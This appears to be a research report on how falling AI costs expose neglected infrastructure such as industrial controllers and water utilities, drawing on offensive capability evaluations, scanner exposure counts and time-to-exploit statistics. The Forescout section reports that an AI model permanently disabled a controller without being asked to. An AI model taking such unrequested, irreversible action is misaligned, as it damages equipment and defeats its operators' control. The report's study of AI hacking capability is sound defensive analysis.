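Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. To assess how well it finds flaws, Epoch AI looked at the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations. After some of them gained access to Mythos Preview, that number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of model use for the search, so the organisations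 may have found more flaws only because they searched more. In one heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Models have improved since that review. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one of the exploitation tests Epoch AI had used. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also tried it on 20 more recent flaws, where it succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. In the tests on real software and hardware in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any at the top level. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human ratings of difficulty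 seem to be a poor guide to what an agent's attempt will cost.

For neglected infrastructure, progress in exploiting flaws probably matters more than progress in finding them. A flaw in an end-of-life device may have been public for years, in which case the attacker pays only to work out how to exploit it.

### An industrial controller

In September 2026, the security company Forescout tested on real equipment whether AI could adapt its researchers' working attack on one industrial controller to a similar one. A first attempt with Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded after about eight hours, but the researchers had to help it past false leads and dead ends, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The model fees for that final stage were $535.74, according to *$536 and 8 Hours* (Paganini, 2026).

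That price omits the researchers' time, their earlier work on the first controller, and the device itself, which the AI permanently disabled in a later experiment without being asked to. An extortionist whose AI made this mistake would have less to bargain with, and a town could lose its controller to an attacker who only meant to explore.

The $536 is also a development cost, which an attacker can spread over every target the result works on. If it worked on 100 identical controllers, the cost would be about $5 per controller. If a utility owned the only one of its kind, the attacker would have to recover the whole sum from that utility. Unusual equipment therefore keeps some of its accidental protection, but much less than it had when the work took weeks of a specialist's time.

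It is unclear how long agents will need so much help with industrial equipment. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and is well behind the models that solved AISI's hardened range. AISI also has a range built around industrial equipment, which Mythos Preview failed to finish in the first evaluation. It got stuck in the section with ordinary office computers, so AISI did not take the result as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. By June, according to Epoch AI, AISI had recorded Mythos Preview finishing the range in three of ten runs, while no other model had finished it.

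Many attackers may not need anything so elaborate. Paganini notes that Forescout itself cited attacks on US water utilities in which intruders misused exposed controllers without a sophisticated exploit.

### How fast will the price fall?

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe a faster drop on a PhD-level science exam, where the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If the cost of attacks fell 13-fold a year, the $168 run on AISI's hardened range would cost about $13 after one year and $1 after two.

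Hacking costs may not follow this trend. Roodman's five tests covered mathematics, science and games, but not hacking. The rate varies a lot even within mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on another. An exam also stays the same from year to year, while defenders patch at least some of their systems and may add new protections.

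Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used about 21,000 posted prices to study what buyers pay, and found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Models that reason at length use more tokens, and token use grew faster than the price per token fell. This is compatible with Roodman's finding, because Roodman tracked the lowest price of a fixed level of ability, while many buyers move up to better models that do more work on each task. An attacker who needs the newest model for a well-defended target is more like Zhu's buyers. For a neglected system, last year's ability may be enough, and its price falls quickly.

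The few price comparisons for hacking itself also show falling costs. On AISI's hardened range, the median cost fell by a factor of 2.6 from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a larger fall in the cost of finding one serious flaw in a web browser's code. Early in 2026, the best generally available model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. A later model found it for $43 in July, and another found it in 13 minutes for about $4 in September. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and it tested only one flaw, which it already knew was there, so these prices exclude the cost of searching code that turns out to be sound.

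AI agents can also carry out longer attacks on a fixed computing budget than they used to. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability and a set number of tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than that trend.

### Costs besides computing

False leads may cost an attacker more than the model does. In the website tests, finding the hidden text confirmed that the agent had succeeded. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that without such a signal, agents report more false flaws and exaggerate minor ones. Suppose nine reports in ten are wrong, and a person paid $60 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each one. Each real success then costs $150 in checking, many times the price of a $2 run. Newer models reduce this cost. Epoch AI thinks a lower rate of false alarms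 is one of Mythos Preview's main advantages, partly because a model that can exploit a flaw can prove it is real.

Probing a system with AI takes a lot of human work, even for people with full access to it. When AISI used AI models to look for set-up mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, staff from three teams spent two weeks on it. They found several real problems, one of them serious. An outsider would not have to fix what the agent found, but would know much less about the system.

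Attackers who are noticed may also have to replace servers and internet addresses that end up on block lists, and the prices measured in these tests don't include that cost. An active defence can also make attempts fail, though neglected systems don't have one. Alias Robotics, which develops automated defence software, claims in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that an automated defender cut attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55% by changing a network's set-up during the attack.

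Companies that host AI models can ban users they catch attacking others, so an attacker may lose an account halfway through a campaign and have to find another. Bans don't affect anyone who runs an open-weight model on private machines. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An attacker who uses an open-weight model to avoid bans therefore has a less capable one, which is a handicap against a hardened network but may not matter against an old pump station.

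Human supervision also costs money, but attacks can become much cheaper without eliminating it. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that AI changes the economics as soon as it speeds up the steps that used to need a rare specialist, even if a person still directs the whole operation. This is a security company's argument rather than a measurement, but it fits the controller test, in which experts guided the work and the AI did much of it.

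Costs other than computing also limit how much an attacker gains from cheaper models. If an attempt costs $10, of which $2 is model fees and $8 is everything else, a 13-fold fall in model prices lowers the total only to about $8.15. To reduce it much further, the attacker also has to automate the checking and supervision.

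## Which systems become newly exposed?

Cheaper probing can weaken the protection of systems that are already on the internet. How much protection a system loses depends on what was keeping attackers away. Some equipment took specialist knowledge to attack. Other systems were worth too little to justify an attacker's time, had never been examined closely, or ran one-off software that no ready-made attack worked on. Common devices that still use their factory passwords had none of these protections, and simple automated attacks have been reaching them for years.

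Neglected systems often have several of these protections at once. A pump station outside town, for example, might be unfamiliar to most attackers, worth little to a thief, and missing from the utility's own records. If AI agents make it easy to find and understand, thieves may still leave it alone because it holds nothing they can sell, but that would not deter a saboteur.

### Unfamiliar equipment

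Industrial controllers have some protection because most people who attack office computers have never studied the controllers' protocols (agreed message formats). AI is already weakening this protection. In Forescout's test, a model adapted an attack to a new controller for $536 in fees, although experts had to help it.

Unfamiliar industrial protocols never protected equipment as well as they seemed to, because much of it can also be reached through ordinary IT services. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Censys's finding that more than 80% of exposed industrial systems also run such a service, such as a web server. An attacker may therefore not need to understand the industrial protocol. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a study for the security-ratings company Bitsight, found that the number of devices exposed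 through these services is slowly rising, and that manufacturers build the services into newer controllers. The screens that operators use to run a plant are even easier to exploit, since they are designed to make the equipment simple to use. Censys researchers called them the most concerning industrial exposures.

Forescout (2026) explains that many older controllers also accept commands from anyone who can reach them, because their designers expected them to stay on isolated networks. An intruder can do harm without knowing what the equipment does. In the July attacks on US water systems, intruders locked operators out of their controllers and disconnected the controllers from the network. According to SecureWorld, some towns issued boil-water notices and ran equipment by hand for long periods, although CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

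Specialist knowledge matters more to an attacker who wants a particular physical effect, such as too much chlorine in the water. Umbelino cites a finding by the industrial security company Dragos that attackers now steal configuration files and alarm records to learn how their targets' physical processes work. Studying these files takes a person a long time, but an AI agent could do much of it. Cheap AI may therefore help intruders more with causing deliberate damage than with getting in, which was often already easy.

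Industrial equipment is also less varied than you might expect from the number of brands. According to Umbelino, one software package runs controllers from more than 500 makers, so a flaw in it could affect hundreds of products. In Herley's model, variety protects weak systems only if each kind needs a different attack, so controllers from different brands that run the same software may count as one kind.

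Attackers are already trying equipment that few people would think of as a target. *What Refrigerator Hacks Reveal About ICS Exposure* (Lake, 2026) describes waves of cyberattacks on refrigerators across Europe. Such attacks need not involve AI, but they suggest that being an unusual target no longer offers much protection.

### Low value

Small water utilities are the clearest example of systems that were not worth a criminal's time. The United States has roughly 148,000 public water systems, counting those at places such as campsites and schools, and more than 16,000 wastewater plants. Forescout reports that over 70% of the water systems EPA inspects fail basic security checks, such as whether the utility has removed former employees' access. The inspected systems may not be representative, but with a failure rate this high, many utilities seem to have stayed safe mainly because nobody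 tried to attack them.

These systems are worth little to a thief, but other people may depend on them. Forescout describes a closed-door simulation of an attack on 5,000 US utilities, in which the loss of water led to hospital evacuations and interrupted drug manufacturing.

Cheap probing removes only part of this protection, because a thief still has to collect the money. Exposure increases most for organizations that could always have paid a thief something but whose systems took too long to study, such as a mid-sized utility with a billing department.

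Attackers who want publicity don't need to collect payment from their victims. Umbelino describes a political hacking group that spent a year going through lists of exposed industrial systems to find soft targets. Umbelino thinks the group probably had no great industrial skill and chose these systems because "the targets are cheap to find and the headlines write themselves". A village water tower is a poor target for extortion, but an attack on it can make a frightening news story. If agents make such systems even easier to reach, groups like this have the most to gain, because attempting the attack is nearly all the work they have to do.

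Small organisations' websites have much the same protection. A sports club's site might hold a few hundred names and a payment form, which is too little for a skilled person to bother with. In the tests by Wiz Research and Irregular, a successful attack by an agent on a website with a known flaw cost less than $10. The cost per success is much higher when most sites have no flaw to find. But an intruder can use a hijacked site to host fraudulent pages, so even a site whose owner has no money is worth something.

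These websites are hard to count from outside. Scanners mainly probe numerical addresses, while visitors reach a website by its name, and one machine may host thousands of sites. Nobody can tell from a site's reply how many staff its owner has.

### Being unknown

Few systems can now stay undiscovered for long. In September 2024, staff at the search engine company Censys put 100 decoy machines online and waited for scanners to find them. Their technical account, *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025), reports that Censys found the decoys' services after 12.3 hours on average, while a rival search engine took 76.5 hours. The decoys were in a large commercial data centre, where Censys scans more often than elsewhere, so a pump on a mobile network might stay unnoticed for longer.

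Some services are still hard to find. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys finds 97% to 98% of services on commonly used ports, but only 62% of all services. Scanning every port on every address takes Censys nine months.

Most unknown systems, though, have already appeared in scans, and nobody paid attention to the results. After the July attacks, Forescout (2026) looked for other signs of neglect in the affected cities. It found remote-access services that their owners had abandoned for months or years, with names that linked them to water or other utilities. One server had shown only its software's default start page since April 2019. In a list of millions of scan results, that page looks like countless others, so a person would have no reason to examine it, but an agent that costs very little to run can examine them all.

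Censys tracked four widely used business products from January 2024 to May 2026, and Pogorelec reports that the oldest versions' share of each product's installations changed by about one percentage point or less. Someone probably set up these old copies and forgot them. Owners of one product had been upgrading about 1.9% of their systems a month until a ransomware gang claimed to have attacked it. By January 2025, 63% of the systems that Censys saw again had moved to a newer version, evidently because the publicity prompted owners who were still paying attention to act.

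Cheap probing may change little for the forgotten copies. The software is popular, so criminals have already had ready-made attacks for many of its flaws. If an old copy appears untouched after years, it was probably not worth taking over, or an intruder may have been using it since 2024 without anyone noticing.

Attackers may also know that a system exists without knowing who owns it. About 70% of exposed industrial systems are on consumer and mobile networks, which makes their owners hard to warn. It also hinders extortionists, who need to know where to send a demand, but not saboteurs, who don't need the owner's name. Owners can sometimes be identified, though. In 2024, Censys matched exposed water-control screens to 268 US towns and cities, and an attacker's agent could do similar work.

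### One-off custom software

A county might issue building permits through a program that one contractor wrote in 2009. The program may be full of flaws, but no catalogue lists them, and attack tools made for popular products do not work on it. To break in, an attacker would have to study that one program, and what they learned would be useless anywhere else.

AI agents threaten this protection more directly than the others. In tests by Wiz Research and Irregular, agents broke into nine practice websites, each with its own flaw. Custom software like this also tends to be on the ordinary web, which AI models have far more information about than they do about pumps, and an attacker can practise without buying a physical copy. The program is still helped by the fact that agents did worse when they had to choose where to look. It is also safer if the county's permits are of no use to a criminal.

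The amount of custom software is growing because AI has made it easy to write. Durumeric, Censys's chief executive, said companies were struggling to keep track of their software even before employees began building their own AI applications. These applications can often reach emails, financial records and internal databases, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). When the employee who built one leaves, the company may have nobody who knows how it works or that it is still running.

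### Common devices with default passwords

In November 2023, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into a device at a remote pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and left an anti-Israel message on its screen. Censys' *Research Report* (2024) notes that the maker was known for shipping that product line with default passwords. An attacker with a list of addresses and the factory password can break into devices like this without an AI agent or much skill.

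Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) describes such systems as targets of opportunity. Attackers may search for a particular country or manufacturer, but they end up with whichever systems have poor security. Censys counted the systems online in four product families that Iranian groups had attacked or shown an interest in, and found that each count fell between June 2025 and March 2026, by 2.8% to 30.9%. The 30.9% fall was the smallest in number, from 123 systems to 85. The most common family, which manages buildings, fell by 6.9% overall to about 40,200, despite an unexplained jump to more than 62,000 in September. Warnings may have helped a little, but most of the systems were still online in March.

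Attackers also target routers. When Forescout left decoy industrial equipment online for 90 days, the routers attracted 67% of the malicious activity, according to BetaNews' *Industrial routers on the front line of attacks*. Most of the requests were attempts to guess a password.

End-of-life routers and firewalls mostly belong in this group, even if their owners have changed the password. Makers sold them in large numbers, many of their flaws are public and no patch is coming, so an attacker can use one working attack against every unit of the same model. AI agents add little to that. They could matter more for models that sold too few units to interest attackers before, and after a break-in. A simple automated attack usually puts the router to some standard use and moves on. An agent could explore the network behind it, as agents did in AISI's simulated networks, and might find a controller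 that was never visible from the internet.

### AI services create new neglect

Most neglected systems are old, but companies have recently put many new ones online. According to Censys's October report, the number of addresses with exposed AI software rose 63% between October 2025 and July 2026, from 164,088 to 267,915. Companies and individuals run this software themselves, often to connect an AI model to databases and other services. A preview of the report gave higher totals, about 183,000 and 294,000, for a slightly different list of products. Both versions show growth of about 60%, so the growth rate seems more reliable than either set of totals.

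One AI agent that people can run on their own machines first came with a control panel on 5 January 2026. Censys could see two of these panels from the internet six days later, and 85,478 by 7 April. Sabin gives a figure of more than 54,000 from the same October report, so many owners may have since taken their panels offline or protected them. Exposure on this scale can evidently shrink quickly when the owners are recent, interested users, but it is harder to get the owners of thirty-year-old pumps to act.

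The most common product, which automates office tasks, accounted for almost 114,000 of the exposed systems. Of those with a visible version number, 76% ran a version with at least one critical flaw. These systems store passwords and keys for the other services they connect to, so an attacker who breaks into one may gain access to several of those services. Exposed copies of another tool increased by 169% in nine months. That tool has had 18 catalogued flaws since 2024, and attackers have already used four of them.

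This software counts as neglected infrastructure only if people rely on it. A tool that pays a company's invoices becomes infrastructure once the company stops paying them by hand, but a hobbyist's neglected experiment does not, because nobody would miss it. The version figures suggest that many owners are not keeping up with patches, even though the software is new and patches are easy to get.

AI services are exposed to both simple automation and agents. Simple automation can attack the products themselves, as it does routers, because they are common and their flaws are public. But each company builds its own custom tools on top of these products, and a simple attack would not be able to make use of them. An agent that got into an invoicing tool, for example, could read how it works and redirect payments.

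### Counting exposed industrial systems

Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports about 134,000 exposed industrial systems in early 2026, up roughly 4% from 129,000 in 2024. The United States has over 40,000 of them (32%), more than four times as many as Turkey, which ranks second.

Europe's share fell from 36.5% to 32%. Since the total barely changed, the number of systems in Europe must also have fallen, from about 47,000 to 43,000. France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of the drop in share. Censys mentions new European security rules as a possible factor but says its data cannot establish the cause. Bitsight's separate count also found large falls in Belgium during 2025 in several kinds of industrial system, although exposed building controls using one common protocol rose by 80%.

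The global rise of 4% is small enough to be uncertain. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported an earlier version of the same count, with 138,000 systems and a rise of 7%. In August, Censys removed some systems that were probably not industrial equipment, which cut the increase by almost half. Censys (2026) kept the lower figure in the full report in October.

Other counts are higher. Bitsight found an average of about 170,000 a month for most of 2025. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, a peer-reviewed study, found around 150,000, and Censys itself gave a figure of 145,000 in Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024). They were not all counting the same thing:

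| Source | Period | Unit | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Censys | 2024 | Services | Over 145,000 |
| Censys | 2024 | Machines, on average | About 129,000 |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Machines, on average | About 134,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025 | Addresses seen in a month, 13 protocols | About 170,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025 | Addresses seen in a month, 15 protocols | About 180,000 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | 2024 to 2025 | Addresses, 17 protocols, decoys included | About 150,000 |

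One machine can run several services, which probably explains much of the gap between Censys's two figures for 2024. Counts also depend on the choice of protocols. Adding two raised Bitsight's count by about 10,000.

Bitsight's figures are probably higher than Censys's mainly because devices change addresses. A device on a mobile network may get a new address several times a month, and Bitsight counts every address it sees that month. In a hypothetical month when 100,000 devices kept one address and another 35,000 changed theirs once, Bitsight would count 170,000 addresses for 135,000 devices. Nobody has published the real rate of change. Umbelino acknowledges the problem and stopped using yearly totals for countries because they exaggerate it. Censys removes addresses soon after they stop responding. In the 2024 comparison by Durumeric and colleagues, Censys had checked every service it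 listed within the previous 48 hours.

Scanners also differ in how carefully they verify what a system is. Durumeric and colleagues could confirm about 2,600 of the 216,000 systems that a rival search engine reported as running one type of controller software. The rival had apparently labelled ordinary web servers as controllers because their replies contained two common words. Durumeric and colleagues have a commercial interest in making their competitors look bad, but they explain how they checked, and it would be hard to produce such a large error just by choosing a favourable test.

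Another problem is that many of the apparent industrial systems are decoys, which security companies and researchers put online to see who attacks them. Mladenov and colleagues looked for signs such as known decoy software and machines that seemed to run implausibly many services. They concluded that about 15% of the systems were decoys in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. For some protocols the share was as high as 92%. About a third of these judgements were low-confidence, so the true figures may be lower.

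A flat count of exposed systems can hide an improvement. If the total stayed at 150,000 while the share of decoys rose from 15% to 25%, the number of real systems would fall from 127,500 to 112,500. Bitsight filters out the decoys it recognises, but the more convincing ones presumably remain in everyone's figures.

Counts of a single product avoid some of these problems. Forescout found that the number of one manufacturer's controllers exposed to the internet fell by 47%, from 7,814 in March 2020 to a low of 4,169 in June 2026. By 3 August, a week after the attacks on water systems, the number had risen 6% to 4,407, but it is too early to tell whether the rise means anything. The manufacturer has warned customers several times since 2018 not to connect these controllers directly to the internet, which may partly explain the long decline. About 8% of the controllers still exposed belong to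 a line that the manufacturer discontinued in 2022 and will not patch again.

Forescout counted these controllers using a public search engine that misses some systems. Durumeric and colleagues tested that engine on the protocol the controllers use, which other makers' products may also use. They confirmed about 4,700 systems through the engine and 7,500 through Censys. If the engine has missed a similar share every year, the decline is still real, but Forescout's current total is too low.

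A 47% fall for one manufacturer is compatible with a small rise overall. Owners may have replaced some of the old controllers with newer products that are just as exposed. Bitsight's evidence that industrial devices are appearing on more ordinary internet services supports this possibility, since a count based on the old protocols would miss a new controller reachable only through its web page.

### What exposure counts leave out

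A count of exposed systems gives an office's heating the same weight as a city's water treatment. More than half of the roughly 40,000 exposed industrial devices that Censys found in the United States in 2024 were building controls. Some of those could be important, such as the ones in hospitals. Censys reports that a hacking group claimed in 2026 to have locked the doors of a Tel Aviv hotel and cut off its water and electricity, but does not confirm the claim. In most buildings, however, an attack would leave a few rooms cold until a caretaker dealt with the problem.

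Counting devices can also overstate the number of possible victims, because one owner may have several. Forescout found 22 exposed controllers in the cities that attackers hit in July. Fifteen were in one city and had neighbouring addresses and similar serial numbers, so they probably belonged to one owner. That owner might have been the city's water utility, which has about the right number of wells and tanks, but nothing in the controllers' replies confirmed it.

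The same 22 controllers show how hard it is to tell from outside whether a system can be broken into. Nineteen ran software with a known flaw that could let an outsider disable them. The flaw matters only if the owner has switched on a particular feature, and Forescout could not check whether that was the case. Forescout also had no confirmation that the July attackers had touched any of the 22 or used a catalogued flaw anywhere. But a controller that accepts commands from anyone is in danger even without a catalogued flaw. A list of software versions can therefore overstate the risk to some devices and miss it entirely in others.

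In Herley's terms, the viable targets among the 134,000 exposed systems are only those an attacker could break into and profit from, so counting them requires knowing what share meets both conditions. Agents may raise that share even if the number of exposed systems stays the same. Europe could remove thousands of controllers from the internet and still have more viable targets than before if the remaining ones became much cheaper to attack.

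Counts also don't show what share of industrial devices is exposed, because nobody knows how many exist in any large country. Umbelino found about 1,100 exposed systems in Portugal and 2,600 in the United Kingdom, and tried to compare them by dividing each count by the energy the country's industry uses. Portugal had more exposed systems per unit of energy. Energy use is a rough substitute for the number of devices, as Umbelino accepts, because a steelworks uses an enormous amount of energy but may have fewer controllers than a food factory.

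An average count of exposed systems over several months doesn't show how many were exposed only briefly, and persistent probing is good at catching those. If a different 1,000 systems were online by mistake each week, the average would rise by 1,000, but an attacker who scanned every week could find 52,000 systems in a year. Scanners cannot easily measure this turnover because a new device looks much like an old one with a new address.

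Most industrial equipment can't be reached directly from the internet, so scans from outside can't count it. It sits behind a firewall, often on the same network as office computers or on a network poorly separated from them. According to Dragos figures cited by Umbelino, fewer than 10% of industrial networks have any monitoring, and in 30% of the incidents that responders investigated in 2025, the first clue was an employee's feeling that something was wrong. An attacker who gets in through the office network or a contractor's remote connection could reach old controllers that no one has counted. Skilled people have always been able to do this by hand, but it took so long that they seldom did it to small utilities.

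## How soon are flaws exploited?

Attackers now use some flaws before a patch exists, and security companies warn that owners have little time to patch. But the companies' average times to exploitation for 2025 range from minus 7 days to 120 days, because they measure between different events and count different flaws. For neglected infrastructure, how soon attackers first use a flaw matters less than whether they use an old one at all and how often they return to look for it.

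### What each study measures

Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. The interval is negative if the attack comes first. A flaw that attackers use before a patch exists is called a zero-day.

The longest-running figures come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. It measures the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives that average as 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and 5 days in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that it then fell to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) concludes that attacks now routinely begin before a patch is out.

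The security company Rapid7 (2026) measured how quickly flaws enter CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists flaws with evidence of real attacks. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025. The median would also fall if CISA listed flaws faster while attackers kept the same pace. Rapid7 also found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146.

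VulnCheck, which sells information about exploited flaws, keeps a larger catalogue than CISA. It added 884 flaws in 2025, while CISA added 245, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). VulnCheck measures the time from a flaw's publication in the public register to the earliest evidence of an attack. The median was 120 days for 2025 and 80 days for the first half of 2026, according to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

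| Company | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average for 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandiant | Maker releases a patch | First known attack | Mean of −7 days (estimate) |
| Rapid7 | Flaw is published | CISA lists the flaw | Median of 5 days |
| VulnCheck | Flaw is published | Earliest evidence of an attack | Median of 120 days |

People often cite Verizon's annual report alongside these studies, but its headline figure measures how data breaches start, not how soon attackers exploit flaws. In the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, which made flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time. That share could have grown without any attacker getting faster, because the median organisation also had 50% more known exploited flaws to patch.

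### Why the averages disagree

Mandiant's mean can fall below zero because it combines zero-days with flaws that attackers began using only after a patch was released. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant analysed 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, of which 97 (70%) were zero-days. In earlier years the share was 61% to 62%, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*.

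That change in the mix lowers the mean by itself. Suppose attackers use the average zero-day 20 days before its patch and the average other flaw 60 days after. If 62% of the flaws are zero-days, the mean is

0.62 × (−20) + 0.38 × 60 ≈ 10 days

If 70% of exploited flaws are zero-days, the mean falls from 10 days to 4, although no attacker has become faster. The intervals are invented, but any realistic ones would have a similar effect.

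A mean is also sensitive to extreme cases, so it can fall when investigators discover earlier attacks, even if attackers have not become faster. Kutscher reports that some spies have stayed inside network equipment for nearly 400 days before anyone noticed. If investigators found that attackers had first used one of the 138 flaws 400 days before its patch, rather than on the day of the patch, the mean for all 138 would fall by almost three days.

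The number of zero-days doesn't explain the latest falls in Mandiant's mean, which went from 5 days in 2023 to minus 1 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2025. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Zero-days may have made up a larger share of the flaws in the average, attackers may have started using them earlier, or investigators may have found more of the early attacks. We can't tell which from the yearly counts. The counts also include only detected zero-days, and Charrier and colleagues think they miss many attacks on network equipment, which usually can't run detection software.

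Attackers did get faster at exploiting patched flaws, at least up to 2023. Of the 2023 flaws first exploited after a patch came out, attackers used 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. In earlier years, at least a quarter of such flaws took more than six months, but only two of the 2023 flaws did. Some of these dates are estimates, because reports often give only the month or quarter of the first attack. The study also came out in October 2024, so it leaves out any 2023 flaws that attackers first used after that. Earlier editions presumably had a similar cut-off, so the trend is more reliable than the average.

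VulnCheck has no such cut-off. It counts every flaw that it first saw exploited in a given year, however long ago the flaw became public:

| Age of the flaw at the first known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked on or before publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
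| Total | 884 | 495 |

The 320 flaws that were over a year old raise the 2025 median considerably. Attackers had used more than half of the other 564 within a month of publication. The old flaws probably explain much of the gap between VulnCheck's 120 days and Rapid7's 5, since Rapid7's analysis concentrates on newly disclosed flaws.

VulnCheck's median fell to 80 days because, as the table also shows, attackers used a larger share of the flaws between one month and one year after publication and a smaller share after more than a year. The share they used within 31 days barely changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in the first half of 2026, so an owner who patches within a month would still fix about the same share of these flaws before attackers use them.

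Among exploited flaws, the share that attackers used on or before the day of publication was 23.6% in 2024, 28.96% in 2025 and 23.43% in early 2026, so the rise in 2025 may have been a fluctuation. VulnCheck warns that not all of these flaws were zero-days. Some flaws enter the public register late. VulnCheck published the entries for 81 of the flaws exploited in 2025, and it spent much of that year registering flaws in camera systems. A camera flaw that attackers had used for three years before anyone registered it would count as exploited by the day of publication.

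VulnCheck's totals also depend on where it gets its data. In 2025 it added a large new source of attack reports, and in October it began using its own decoys, which are real vulnerable machines that record attacks. It recorded 165 newly exploited flaws in June 2025, compared with 64 in May and 89 in July. The June jump seems more likely to reflect a batch of new data than a one-month surge in attacks.

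All three companies record the first known attack anywhere in the world. A spy agency may use a zero-day against one ministry and keep it secret for months. That attack counts as the first even if no one tries the flaw on a small utility for another five years. The averages therefore measure when a flaw is first used against anyone, which is much earlier than when most owners face the danger.

### Flaws that nobody uses

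Each average also leaves out the flaws that attackers have never used, which are nearly all of them. In the first half of 2026, the 495 newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of the flaws published in the same period, which implies that roughly 35,000 were published. That ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The claim that attackers exploit flaws within five days is therefore true only of a small and unusual group.

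VulnCheck found that roughly 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The number of published flaws rose 45% from one half-year to the next. If the number exploited early stayed flat despite that growth, a new flaw's chance of being exploited within a month fell by almost a third. The data are still incomplete, because evidence of an attack often appears long after the attack.

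Of the flaws disclosed in 2023 with a published exploit or a demonstration of one, 72% had no known attacks. Neither publicity nor a published exploit reliably predicted when attacks would begin. Mandiant's analysts thought the difficulty of the attack and the value of the target mattered more, and they compared two flaws to show this. Attackers used a simple flaw in a website payment add-on soon after an exploit appeared. They took much longer to use a complicated flaw in a security product, even though it drew attention immediately.

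This fits Herley's account, in which attackers pass over anything that takes more skilled work than it would repay.

### What speed means for a system that is never patched

Verizon found that the median time to patch a known exploited flaw fully was 43 days. For an owner who works at that pace, it matters a great deal whether attacks start after 63 days or after 5. It matters little for a controller that will stay in service for another 15 years and never receive a patch. If attackers start using a new flaw after 63 days, the controller is in danger for the remaining 5,412 days. If they start after 5 days, it is in danger for 5,470 days, which is about 1% longer.

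Whether attackers ever use the flaw matters much more than how soon they do. If they would never have used it, but cheaper probing makes it worthwhile after ten years, the controller is in danger for its remaining five years instead of not at all. This would not appear as faster exploitation in any of the averages. In VulnCheck's data, it would count as a very slow case and raise the median.

Mandiant's count of zero-days excludes end-of-life technologies, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post for Google's security community. This leaves out some of the most neglected equipment. The exclusion is practical, because time to exploit cannot be measured from a patch if the maker will not write one.

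Attackers use old flaws. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck first saw exploited in 2025, 320 (36%) had been public for more than a year and 111 for more than four. Some may have been exploited much earlier without anyone reporting it, so the actual delay between disclosure and first attack was probably shorter than recorded.

Attackers also keep using flaws long after they first appear. Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that 48% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue were under attack about 96% of the time. Only 20% of those persistent flaws dated from 2024 or 2025. Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the chance of renewed attacks on a flaw roughly halves at 30 days, again at 90 days and again at about nine months. After a year, it is about the same as for a flaw that no one has ever exploited. The two findings are compatible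 if the second describes flaws that attackers have stopped using, while nearly half of the catalogue remains under almost constant attack.

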